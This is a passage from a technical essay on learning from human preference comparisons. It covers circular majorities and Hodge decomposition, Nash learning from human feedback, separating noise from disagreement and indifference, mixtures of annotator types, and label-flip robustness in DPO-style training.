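| Multinomial logit | Top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Single best | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

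They conclude that richer feedback generally helps, but the evidence is mixed. Going from the single best response to the top two improved all three figures for Mallows-RMJ, but only one of the three for the multinomial logit, by 0.2 points. The large gains on AlpacaEval nearly disappear after the adjustment for length, so much of the improvement may come from longer answers. On Gemma-2-9B-it, another small model, Mallows-RMJ with the top two scored 59.8 per cent on AlpacaEval against DPO's 56.1, but 55.6 against 58.0 after the adjustment. Mallows-RMJ's lead on Arena-Hard was one point, well within the margin of error.

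The experiments also contain no disagreement between annotators, because a single reward model ranked every list. Borda, plurality and any other sensible rule would choose the same winner for each prompt. The differences in the table must therefore come from how the losses behave in limited training, and they don't show which voting rule would serve people who disagree.

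## What does a loss learn when preferences run in a circle?

Majority preferences can run in a circle even when each annotator's ranking is consistent. Suppose one third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, one third rank them B, C, A, and one third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

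A single person can produce the same pattern by using several criteria, as Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. If ranking the responses by accuracy, brevity and tone gives Condorcet's three orders, an annotator who picks whichever of two responses is better on most criteria will choose in a circle.

A loss that fits one score to each response still produces a ranking when preferences run in a circle. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the logistic and squared losses both rank responses by Borda score, which gives a three-way tie in Condorcet's example. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that when no vote is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

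Checking every group of three responses is enough to tell whether there is a cycle. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that if a fixed number of annotators (at least three) rank responses at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. The same holds if the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce formula with weights in a bounded range. But with unlimited annotators, that model would produce no cycles among responses with different weights, because most annotators would prefer the response with the larger weight in each pair. The cycles come from having few annotators, so the theorem is a good reason not to trust a small panel's majorities but weak evidence that a whole population's preferences are circular.

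### Which order the scores give

Suppose A beats B with 60 per cent of the votes, B beats C with 60 per cent, and C beats A with 90 per cent. Any ranking agrees with at most two of these three majorities, so if every annotator had a ranking, the three shares would add up to at most 200 per cent. Here they add up to 210, which makes these preferences more circular than Condorcet's. If each annotator judged all three pairs, at least a tenth of them gave circular answers.

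Write $m_{ij}$ for the margin of $i$ over $j$, meaning the share of votes for $i$ minus one half, and $w_{ij}$ for the number of comparisons. The squared loss is

$$\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j-m_{ij})^2.$$

Minimising it finds the set of score differences closest to the margins. Jiang and colleagues show that with $n$ responses and equal numbers of comparisons, each score is the response's total margin divided by $n$:

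$$s_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j m_{ij}.$$

The scores of A, B and C are therefore −0.1, 0 and 0.1. (IPO uses margins twice as large, which doubles the scores.)

| Pair | Margin | Fitted score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| C over A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The fitted order is C, B, A, which reverses two of the three majorities. The remainder is 0.2 at every step around the circle, and no scores could account for it because score differences around a circle always add up to zero.

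The logistic loss gives the same order, with scores of about −0.42 for A, 0 for B and 0.42 for C. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it also finds the closest match to the vote shares, but with distance measured by KL divergence. The fit predicts that B beats A and C beats B with 60 per cent of the votes each, whereas in the data A beats B and B beats C by that same share. It also predicts that C beats A with 70 per cent. The hinge loss puts C ahead of A by 1 and is the same wherever B falls between them.

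Unlike these orders, B, C, A and C, A, B misorder the fewest judgments, since each overrules a single 60 per cent majority. Choosing an order this way is called Kemeny's rule in voting theory. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem on how far it can differ from the Borda rule when everyone ranks every response. Each rule must place the other's first response above the other's last, but the two orders need not agree on anything else.

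Changing how often each pair is compared can reverse the whole order. If the developer collects a tenth as many comparisons of C with A as of each other pair, most of the error falls on that rarely compared pair. The squared loss then gives A, B and C scores of 0.05, 0 and −0.05, so A comes first and C last. The order reverses at the point where C and A are compared a quarter as often as the other pairs. All three responses tie there, under both the squared and the logistic loss.

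### Measuring the circular part

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They use the Hodge decomposition, a method from geometry, to split the margins into three parts: score differences, inconsistencies around triangles of compared responses, and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. The last part is always zero if annotators have compared every pair.

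Distinguishing these parts can show which comparisons to trust. In an example from the paper, food lovers' collective preferences may form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A ranking of all six foods would then be reliable only for comparisons between the two groups.

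The overall measure is the sum of the squared remainders divided by the sum of the squared margins. In the example with A, B and C this is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67, so scores account for only a third of the pattern. The measure for a single pair is the average inconsistency around a triangle divided by the pair's fitted score difference. A value above 1 means that the circular part outweighs the ranking, and the value for A and B is 2.

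The paper applies both measures to six films rated by Netflix users. The overall ratio was 0.30 when margins were based on which film each user rated higher. Only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*, had values above 1 (3.6 and 4.1, in two different triangles), and ranking methods disagreed about which of the two was better. The paper also reports an overall ratio of 1.15 for another way of computing margins. The overall ratio is defined as a share of a total, which can't exceed 1, so the published ratios may not follow the stated formula.

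Even a correctly computed ratio can be above zero when there is no cycle, because margins can fail to add up without one. For example, if every annotator ranked the same six films in the same order, all the margins would be one half, and the ratio would be 0.22. Using log-odds as the margins avoids this problem for Bradley–Terry data, but log-odds are infinite when a vote is unanimous.

A low ratio can also be misleading. If each prompt has only one pair of responses, the comparisons contain no loops, so the remainder is zero whatever people's preferences are. A single annotator's ranking of a whole list can't reveal a cycle among annotators either. To use this diagnostic, a developer has to collect many people's judgments of the same several responses.

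### Models without a single score

A model can represent circular preferences if it takes two responses and returns the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. Trained with the logistic loss and unlimited data, it recovers the vote share of every pair, here 60, 60 and 90 per cent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that these shares don't depend on how often each pair is compared, provided the model can represent them. Developers could therefore keep such a model and add to it as the policy changes, whereas a reward model's scores depend on which responses it was trained on. With limited data, the model's estimates will still be less accurate for rarely compared pairs.

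Comparing every pair takes many runs of the model. Twenty responses form 190 pairs, while a reward model needs only 20 runs to score them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces the cost with a general preference model, which computes a short list of numbers for each response and combines two lists with a fixed formula. In the simplest version, each response $y$ has two numbers, $a_y$ and $b_y$, and the log-odds that $y$ beats $z$ are

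$$a_yb_z-b_ya_z.$$

If $b$ is 1 for every response, this is $a_y-a_z$, the Bradley–Terry model. The two numbers can also represent a cycle, which is easiest to see if they are the coordinates of an arrow for each response. If three responses have arrows of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next by the same amount.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, with two numbers per response, the model cannot represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all. If each pair of numbers is drawn as an arrow, a response beats only those whose arrows lie within half a turn on one side of its own, and the arrows of a cycle never all fit into half a turn. Longer lists of numbers can represent some of these cases, but no fixed length can represent them all.

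They therefore add an ordinary score to the circular part:

$$\text{log-odds that } y \text{ beats } z=r_y-r_z+c(y,z),$$

where $c$ is a general preference model. This is a Hodge decomposition of the log-odds. In the running example, the scores $r$ of A, B and C are −0.60, 0 and 0.60, and the circular part is 1.00 at each step. A response that beats everything simply gets a high score. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) makes the same split in a statistical model for comparisons and proves that linear constraints are enough to identify both parts.

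Huang and colleagues report that their model was more accurate than both Bradley–Terry and the general preference model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, with a gain of 1.23 per cent for one small model. Their model did particularly well on questions with ties. These results suggest the extra numbers are useful, but don't show that they capture cycles in anyone's preferences.

### From vote shares to a policy

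Vote shares for every pair don't say which response to give. Munos and colleagues propose to treat the choice as a game. Two players each choose a policy, an annotator compares a response from one with a response from the other, and each player tries to win as often as possible. The aim is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

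When both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name, Nash learning from human feedback.

In the running example, the equilibrium gives A with probability 1/6, B with 2/3 and C with 1/6. Against A, this mixture wins

$$\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac23(0.4)+\tfrac16(0.9)=0.5$$

of the time, and it also wins exactly half the time against B and C. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the most because C beats A so heavily. An opponent has little reason to use A, and without A around, B beats C.

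Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning imitates maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses the winner at random with the probabilities of this equilibrium. It inherits several guarantees:

- No other policy beats it more than half the time.
- If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always gives that response. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, when no vote is tied, this is the only case in which it settles on one response.
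- Clones of a response do not affect the other responses' chances.

A cycle alone does not force the equilibrium to mix responses. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the votes, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth. Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility.

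Munos and colleagues add that the mixture is less sensitive to small changes in the population. In their example, the preferences of three groups of people combine to form a cycle. If the first group makes up 32.3 per cent of the population and the others 33.8 per cent each, a policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry score always gives response 1. If the first group grows to 34.3 per cent, the policy always gives response 2. The equilibrium barely changes, and each response keeps a probability between 32 and 34 per cent. This stability depends on the cycle, because with only two responses the equilibrium switches completely when the vote passes 50 per cent, just as the score-maximising policy does.

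### What the equilibrium costs

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. If a policy simply trains against its latest version, it can go round the circle indefinitely, from A to C to B and back. Averaging all the past policies would solve this, but a developer would have to store many copies of a large model. The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, instead trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference model:

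$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the strength of a KL penalty. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. After $T$ steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With $\tau=0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes exact vote shares and a separate probability for every response, neither of which a language model provides.

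The penalty also weakens the guarantees. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability. With $\tau=0.1$, the equilibrium is about 13, 48 and 39 per cent, instead of 17, 67 and 17 without the penalty. With only two responses, the one that wins 60 per cent of the votes gets a probability of 73 per cent instead of 100.

A developer can also look for the equilibrium when a user sends a prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples $N$ responses from the reference model, compares them with each other, and solves the resulting game. This avoids retraining, but the system has to make new comparisons for every prompt, and their number grows with $N^2$.

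In summarisation tests by Munos and colleagues, judged by PaLM 2, the best version of Nash-MD beat a policy trained on a reward model 60 per cent of the time. A policy trained against only its own latest version beat it just 49 per cent of the time. They caution that the comparison with the reward-model policy isn't fair, because the other policies were trained on a preference model, which may have differed in quality from the reward model.

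### A mixture is not a utility

The equilibrium's probabilities don't measure how good the responses are. A response gets a probability of 1 whether it beats every other with 51 per cent of the votes or with 99 per cent. A response can even become less likely when annotators prefer it more often. If C's share against A rose from 90 to 100 per cent, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C would become 1/7, 5/7 and 1/7. The policy would then give C less often, although C's Borda score would rise.

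If average utilities exist, some single response is at least as good on average as any mixture, because a mixture's average utility is a weighted average of the average utilities of the responses in it. Mixing is a hedge for a developer who can't tell from the votes which response is best on average.

Liu, Long and colleagues see preserving minority preferences as a further benefit of mixtures. In Condorcet's example, a policy that always returns A gives one third of people their favourite response every time, while the equal mixture gives everyone their favourite one third of the time. The mixture is arguably fairer, but it does not increase the total number of favourite responses people receive, which would require knowing who is asking.

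### Is win rate all that preferences support?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that developers should stop looking for utilities in comparison data and judge policies by how often they win. They set two requirements for any measure of a policy's quality. When there is only one prompt, one response and one opposing response, the measure must rise with the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response. It must also weight prompts, responses and opposing responses by how often they occur. They prove that the only measures meeting both requirements have the form

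$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\big(P(y\succ z\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ comes from the policy, $z$ comes from a chosen opponent, and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

The measure works for circular preferences because it needs no scores. But the best response depends on which opponent the developer chooses. In the running example, C does best against an opponent that always gives A, B does best against C, and A does best against B. Nash learning removes this choice by letting the opponent adapt.

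The choice of $h$ can also change which response ranks higher. Suppose an opponent gives two responses equally often. Response X wins 99 per cent of the votes against one and 40 per cent against the other, while Y wins 70 and 75 per cent. Y has the higher average win rate, at 72.5 per cent against 69.5. But if $h$ converts probabilities to log-odds, X has the higher average, at 2.1 against 1.0. Zhang and Ranganath show that standard reward-model training uses log-odds, assuming the Bradley–Terry model is right.

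They prove that if it is right, the same policy is best against every opponent and for every $h$, and that policy always gives the highest-scored response. Munos and colleagues warn that even then, maximising scores can conflict with winning. Both can be true, because the conflict arises when a policy isn't free to give the best response every time. Suppose one policy always gives a response scored 0, while another gives a response scored 10 on 40 per cent of occasions and one scored −3 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 2.2, but beats the first only 43 per cent of the time.

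The theorem shows only what follows from comparisons, and a developer may also want to know how much each improvement matters. The two requirements rule out any measure that takes this into account. In the earlier example of the dangerous medical error, win rate favours the model that polished the style of two other answers.

Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that optimise win rate directly also do worse in practice than theory suggests, because they are hard to optimise. The success of the optimisation predicted a policy's performance better than did the choices that define the target, such as $h$ and the opponent.

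## Can the data separate noise, disagreement and indifference?

Anonymous pairwise votes cannot separate noise, disagreement and indifference. If the votes on two responses split evenly, the annotators may have been careless, belong to two opposed camps, or have no preference. A developer would want to clean the labels in the first case, personalise the model in the second, and leave the choice open in the third. To tell which case applies, the developer needs other kinds of feedback, such as repeat labels, abstentions or choices among three responses.

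### What a vote share leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly which explanations fit a given vote. They assume that each annotator has a lasting type $z$, which covers tastes, habits and ways of reading the instructions. An annotator who compares A with B may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, and the type sets the probability of each. Let $m(z)$ be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, and let $a(z)$ be the probability of having no strict preference. Three quantities describe the population:

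$$\mu=\mathbb{E}[m(z)],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}[m(z)],\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}[a(z)].$$

The first is the net preference for A, the second is lasting disagreement between annotators, and the third is indifference, broadly defined to include ties, refusals and pairs an annotator cannot compare.

When the interface forces a choice, annotators without a preference are assumed to toss a fair coin. A's share of the votes is then $(1+\mu)/2$, which determines $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

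$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

Both limits come from the fact that $|m(z)|$ cannot exceed $1-a(z)$. Averaging this over annotators gives the first limit. For the second, $m^2$ is never larger than $|m|$, so the average of $m^2$, which equals $\tau+\mu^2$, is at most $1-\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for every combination within the limits. Here are three that all give A 70 per cent of the votes:

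| Population | $\mu$ | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A on 70% of occasions and B on the rest | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% have no preference | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

Nobody in the third population prefers B, yet $\tau$ is positive because people who prefer A differ from people who don't care. So a positive $\tau$ alone doesn't prove that there are groups with opposite preferences.

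The fair coin is a generous assumption. If indifferent annotators tended to pick the longer response, the votes would not even determine $\mu$.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Repeat labels reveal $\tau$. Code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1. Two votes then disagree with a probability of one half of one minus their average product. For two different annotators the average product is $\mu^2$. For one annotator asked twice, it is the average of $m^2$, which is $\mu^2+\tau$. Therefore

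$$D_{\text{different}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2},\qquad D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2},\qquad D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In an evenly split vote, two annotators disagree half the time. If annotators also contradict their own earlier answers half the time, $\tau$ is zero and there are no stable differences between them. If they contradict their own answers 10 per cent of the time, $\tau$ is 0.8.

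The proof assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first, given their type, but memory would violate this assumption. Suppose that everybody is indifferent and tosses a coin, but 80 per cent remember their first answer and repeat it. They contradict themselves 10 per cent of the time, so the formula again gives 0.8, even though there is no lasting disagreement. The developer should leave enough time between repeats for annotators to forget their first answers. The order of the responses should also be randomised, or a habit of picking the one on the left will look like a preference.

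Measuring $\tau$ for a single pair of responses takes many labels. In the settings Saravanan and colleagues simulate, their guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated labels and 36,000 ordinary votes to classify one pair with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is loose, but even a rough estimate takes a few hundred repeats. Estimating the average of $\tau$ over a dataset takes far fewer labels per prompt. With three labels per prompt, two from one annotator and one from another, 1,000 prompts give the average with a standard error of at most 0.045.

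Repeat labels also allow the approximation to average utility that an earlier section mentioned. If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model and tastes do not vary too widely, the average utility difference is roughly

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{(2p-1)\,\tau}{8p^2(1-p)^2},$$

where $p$ is A's share of the votes. Suppose half the annotators prefer A by 2 and the rest value the two equally, for an average of 1. The vote share alone gives 0.80, and the correction raises this to 0.95.

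The correction does not help when a small minority has strong preferences. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of annotators preferred A by 5 and the rest preferred B by 0.22. The vote is even, so the correction is zero. Swapping A and B leaves both $\mu$ and $\tau$ unchanged, so no method that uses only two labels per annotator could determine which response has the higher average utility. A method that uses three labels could, because 17.7 per cent of annotators would choose A all three times and 15.4 per cent would choose B all three times.

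### Letting annotators abstain

If annotators can abstain, the share who do gives $\alpha$ directly, and the remaining votes still give $\mu$. Abstentions and repeats together therefore identify all three quantities. Saravanan and colleagues simulated pairs that called for cleaning, personalising or asking further, and gave all three kinds the same vote shares. A rule based on votes alone did little better than guessing. Adding repeats allowed it to detect lasting disagreement, and adding abstentions allowed it to detect indifference, but it needed both to sort all three kinds reliably.

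These simulations satisfy all the model's assumptions, including that annotators abstain if and only if they have no preference. Annotators who are paid by the label may abstain to save effort, or avoid abstaining because they think it makes them look careless. An abstention also doesn't show whether the annotator found the responses equally good or could not judge them.

### Opposed camps cancel in pairs

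To personalise a model, a developer has to know what different groups of annotators want, not only that they disagree. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the linear utilities introduced earlier, with a vector $\beta$ of feature weights for each annotator. They ask whether one vote from each of infinitely many annotators determines the distribution of $\beta$.

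With pairs it does not. Suppose half the annotators have the vector $\beta$ and half have its opposite, $-\beta$. If $x$ is the difference between two responses' features, the share who prefer the first is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top x)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top x)=\tfrac12.$$

When equal numbers of annotators hold $\beta$ and $-\beta$, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference. These opposing annotators also cancel out within any larger population, so the most we can learn from pairwise comparisons is how many more annotators hold $\beta$ than $-\beta$.

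Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that pairs are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences. They are right about the distribution of $\beta$, but under their own assumptions pairs can still identify its average. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so when two responses differ only slightly, the vote share depends almost entirely on the average utility difference. Take the minority that prefers A by 5 and the majority that prefers B by 0.22, and shrink the difference between the responses to a tenth. A now gets 50.7 per cent of the votes, and multiplying the log-odds by ten gives 0.29, close to the true average of 0.30. The earlier impossibility result still holds, because it allowed any utilities for a fixed set of responses, whereas here utilities must be linear in features that can vary by small amounts. Distinguishing 50.7 per cent from an even split at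 two standard errors would take about 19,000 votes.

### What a third response adds

If annotators instead pick the best of three responses, those with opposite preferences no longer cancel out. We can show this by adding numbers to an example from *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Each annotator gives response 3 a weight $e^u$ of 1. In one population, half the annotators give responses 1 and 2 a weight of 4 each, and the other half give both a weight of ¼. In a second population, half give response 1 a weight of 4 and response 2 a weight of ¼, and the other half do the reverse.

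| Population | Every pair | Pick 1 | Pick 2 | Pick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Camps agree that 1 and 2 are alike | 50% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Camps are split between 1 and 2 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 19% |

Response 3 is everyone's middle option in the last population, so few people pick it. The difference between the second and third populations matters for personalisation because a user who liked response 1 would probably like response 2 in the second and dislike it in the third.

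Picks like those in the last row could also arise if all annotators shared one utility and thought response 3 somewhat worse. But response 3 would then lose 68 per cent of its pairwise votes, whereas here it wins half. In this example, distinguishing the explanations requires both pairs and triples.

The general result comes from economics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that choices of this kind determine the whole distribution of $\beta$, without assuming a shape for it. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for preference tuning, with four conditions:

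- Annotators choose among at least three responses.
- The distribution of $\beta$ has thin enough tails for its moments to determine it, as a Gaussian does.
- The features of each response can vary a little in every direction around zero.
- An annotator's $\beta$ is independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The last condition is plausible when a developer assigns prompts to contractors at random. It fails when users vote on answers to their own questions, because people who ask for poems and people who ask for code probably differ in taste. The theorem also relies on the logit model, in which larger errors have the same effect as a smaller $\beta$, so the distribution mixes how strongly people prefer an answer with how carefully they label.

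Even when all the conditions hold, learning the distribution can be slow. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that the distribution's quantiles are irregularly identified, so no well-behaved estimator of them can halve its error each time the data quadruple.

The developer can also detect the camps by linking two pairwise votes to the same person. In the example, suppose each annotator votes on 1 against 3 and on 2 against 3. The probability that an annotator favours response 3 both times or neither time is 0.68 in the second population, 0.32 in the third, and 0.50 if nobody has a preference. The result is therefore as much a reason to keep annotator identities as it is to show three responses.

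### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a training method, EM-DPO, which assumes a fixed number of types and trains one policy for each. It alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$, from how well that type's current policy predicts the annotator's choices:

$$\gamma_{ik}\propto\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i),$$

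where $\eta_k$ is the type's estimated share of the population. The second step updates the shares and trains each policy with DPO, or its softmax version for triples, weighting each annotator's choices by $\gamma_{ik}$.

An annotator's type is much easier to infer from several choices than from one. Suppose two types are equally common, and the first type's policy gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.8, while the second type's gives 0.5. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 0.62 after one choice and 0.91 after five.

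To test the value of triples, the team simulated users with three personalities. Each user made one choice, picking the best fit from two or three short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The first two personalities were exact opposites, with 30 per cent of users each, and the third had the remaining 40 per cent. The table shows how accurately the best policy for each personality predicted that personality's preferences.

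| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, triples | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Triples helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts. For the third, pairs gave higher accuracy, although triples gave a larger average margin between preferred and rejected phrases (0.73 against 0.59). Pairs probably did better there because the two opposed groups are equally large, so their votes cancel and leave only the third group's preferences. Ordinary DPO, which does not model types, did even better on that group.

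Accuracy for the opposed groups remains far below the accuracy with known types. The distribution may be identifiable with unlimited data, but one choice per user gives little information about that user's type. A choice among three also contains more information than a choice between two, which may explain part of the gain.

A second test gave EM-DPO 32 pairwise answers per simulated user, drawn from opinion polls in four countries. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5 per cent across the countries, compared with 73.0 per cent for ordinary DPO. Combining the policies into one that limits the worst-off group's loss reduced the largest loss for any country to 1.73, from 3.18 with ordinary DPO.

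### How many types can rankings reveal?

Pairs can sometimes reveal types, even though opposing camps can cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that if there are exactly two types and each follows the Bradley–Terry model, pairs over five or more responses almost always determine both sets of scores and the size of each group. Five is the natural threshold because it is the smallest number of responses that gives at least as many vote shares as unknowns. Five responses give ten vote shares for nine unknowns (four score differences for each type and one group size), while four responses give six vote shares for seven unknowns.

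"Almost always" here means that the exceptions together have zero volume. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls this generic identifiability and distinguishes it from strict identifiability, which holds for every population. A population split into equal and opposite camps is one exception. Even populations close to an exception need enormous amounts of data.

For example, suppose 52 per cent of annotators favour response 1 and 48 per cent favour response 2, with weights of 4 and ¼ as before. In a second population, the camps are 53.6 and 46.4 per cent, with milder weights of 2 and ½. Both populations give response 1 exactly 51.2 per cent of votes against response 3, and their votes for response 1 against response 2 differ by only 0.4 percentage points. It would take about 64,000 votes on that pair to distinguish the populations at two standard errors. In best-of-three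 picks, response 3 gets 19 per cent in the first population and 29 per cent in the second, so about 80 picks would be enough.

Other kinds of feedback need fewer responses. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, cites a proof that choices from pairs and triples of three responses are enough to identify any two types of equal size. If the sizes are known but unequal, three responses can fail to identify the types, though Tang proves that these failures have zero volume in the parameter space.

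| Feedback, two types | Responses needed | Works for |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5 | Almost all populations |
| Best of three | 4 | Almost all populations |
| Pairs and best of three | 3 | All populations with equal groups |
| Full rankings | 4 | All populations |

The last row comes from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which studies full rankings when each type follows the Plackett–Luce model. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that with four or more responses, annotators need only give their top three, or their top two together with pairwise votes.

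With $k$ types, Zhao, Piech and Xia prove that some populations are impossible to tell apart if there are at most $2k-1$ responses. With $m\ge 6$ responses, rankings still identify almost all populations as long as

$$k\le\left\lfloor\frac{m-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

Rankings of four responses, the shortest in InstructGPT's data, can always separate two types, but not always three. With rankings of nine responses, the longest, exceptions begin at five types, though separation is still guaranteed for almost all mixtures of up to six. These limits apply to one prompt with unrestricted scores, and a model that shares features across prompts may do better.

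Software returns an answer even when the data may not determine a unique one. Zhao, Piech and Xia cite an earlier analysis of an Irish election that found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. Neither guarantee covers four types and five candidates, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the ballots equally well. EM-DPO has the same weakness, because it produces as many policies as the developer requests whether or not the data support that many types.

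### Random label flips

Now suppose that annotators do share one utility, but some labels are simply wrong. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, a vote share of $p$ becomes

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, every margin shrinks by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, and so do the scores under the squared loss. The logistic loss shrinks large score differences proportionally more than small ones, so no single adjustment of the KL penalty can undo the effect. With two responses and 10 per cent flips, a vote of 60 per cent gives a score difference of 0.32 instead of 0.41, and a vote of 99 per cent gives 2.11 instead of 4.60.

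Under the independent sampling described earlier, the logistic fit still orders responses by Borda score. Label flips change each score $B(y)$ to $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)B(y)$, just as they change vote shares, so the order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

Uneven comparisons remove this protection, as they did with Gaussian errors. Suppose A, B, C and D have utilities 2, 2.1, 1 and 0, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. Without flipped labels, the fit recovers all the utilities. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, the gaps of 1 between A and C and between C and D each shrink to 0.78, which puts A above D by 1.55. The gap of 2.1 between B and D shrinks to 1.47, so the fit wrongly ranks A above B.

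Label flips whose rate depends on the pair can change the fitted order of responses even when every pair is compared equally often. Suppose A beats B with 60 per cent of the votes, B beats C with 80 per cent and A beats C with 86 per cent, as Bradley–Terry scores would predict. Now suppose C contains a subtle error that is hard to spot next to A, so 40 per cent of the labels on that pair flip and A's share against C drops to 57 per cent. Every majority is still correct, but B now has more total wins than A, and the logistic fit puts B above A by 0.04 when A should lead by 0.41. Flips that are more common for closely matched responses do not change the order, provided that a larger utility difference still produces a more lopsided vote.

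If the developer knows the flip rate, a corrected loss removes the effect of uniform flips. With $\ell(d)$ as the original loss when the labelled winner leads by $d$, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Its average over flipped and unflipped labels equals the original loss on clean labels. This is the idea behind robust DPO, or rDPO.

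Another approach does not need the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) considers losses for which $\ell(d)+\ell(-d)$ is a constant $c$, such as $\sigma(-d)$. Under uniform flips the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)+\varepsilon c,$$

so the same scores minimise it with or without flips, however uneven the comparisons are. The cost is that such a loss can't be convex unless it is a straight line, and $\sigma(-d)$ recovers no utility differences. With two responses it pushes the majority's choice up without limit. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) also finds that the usual logistic ranking losses lack this kind of symmetry.

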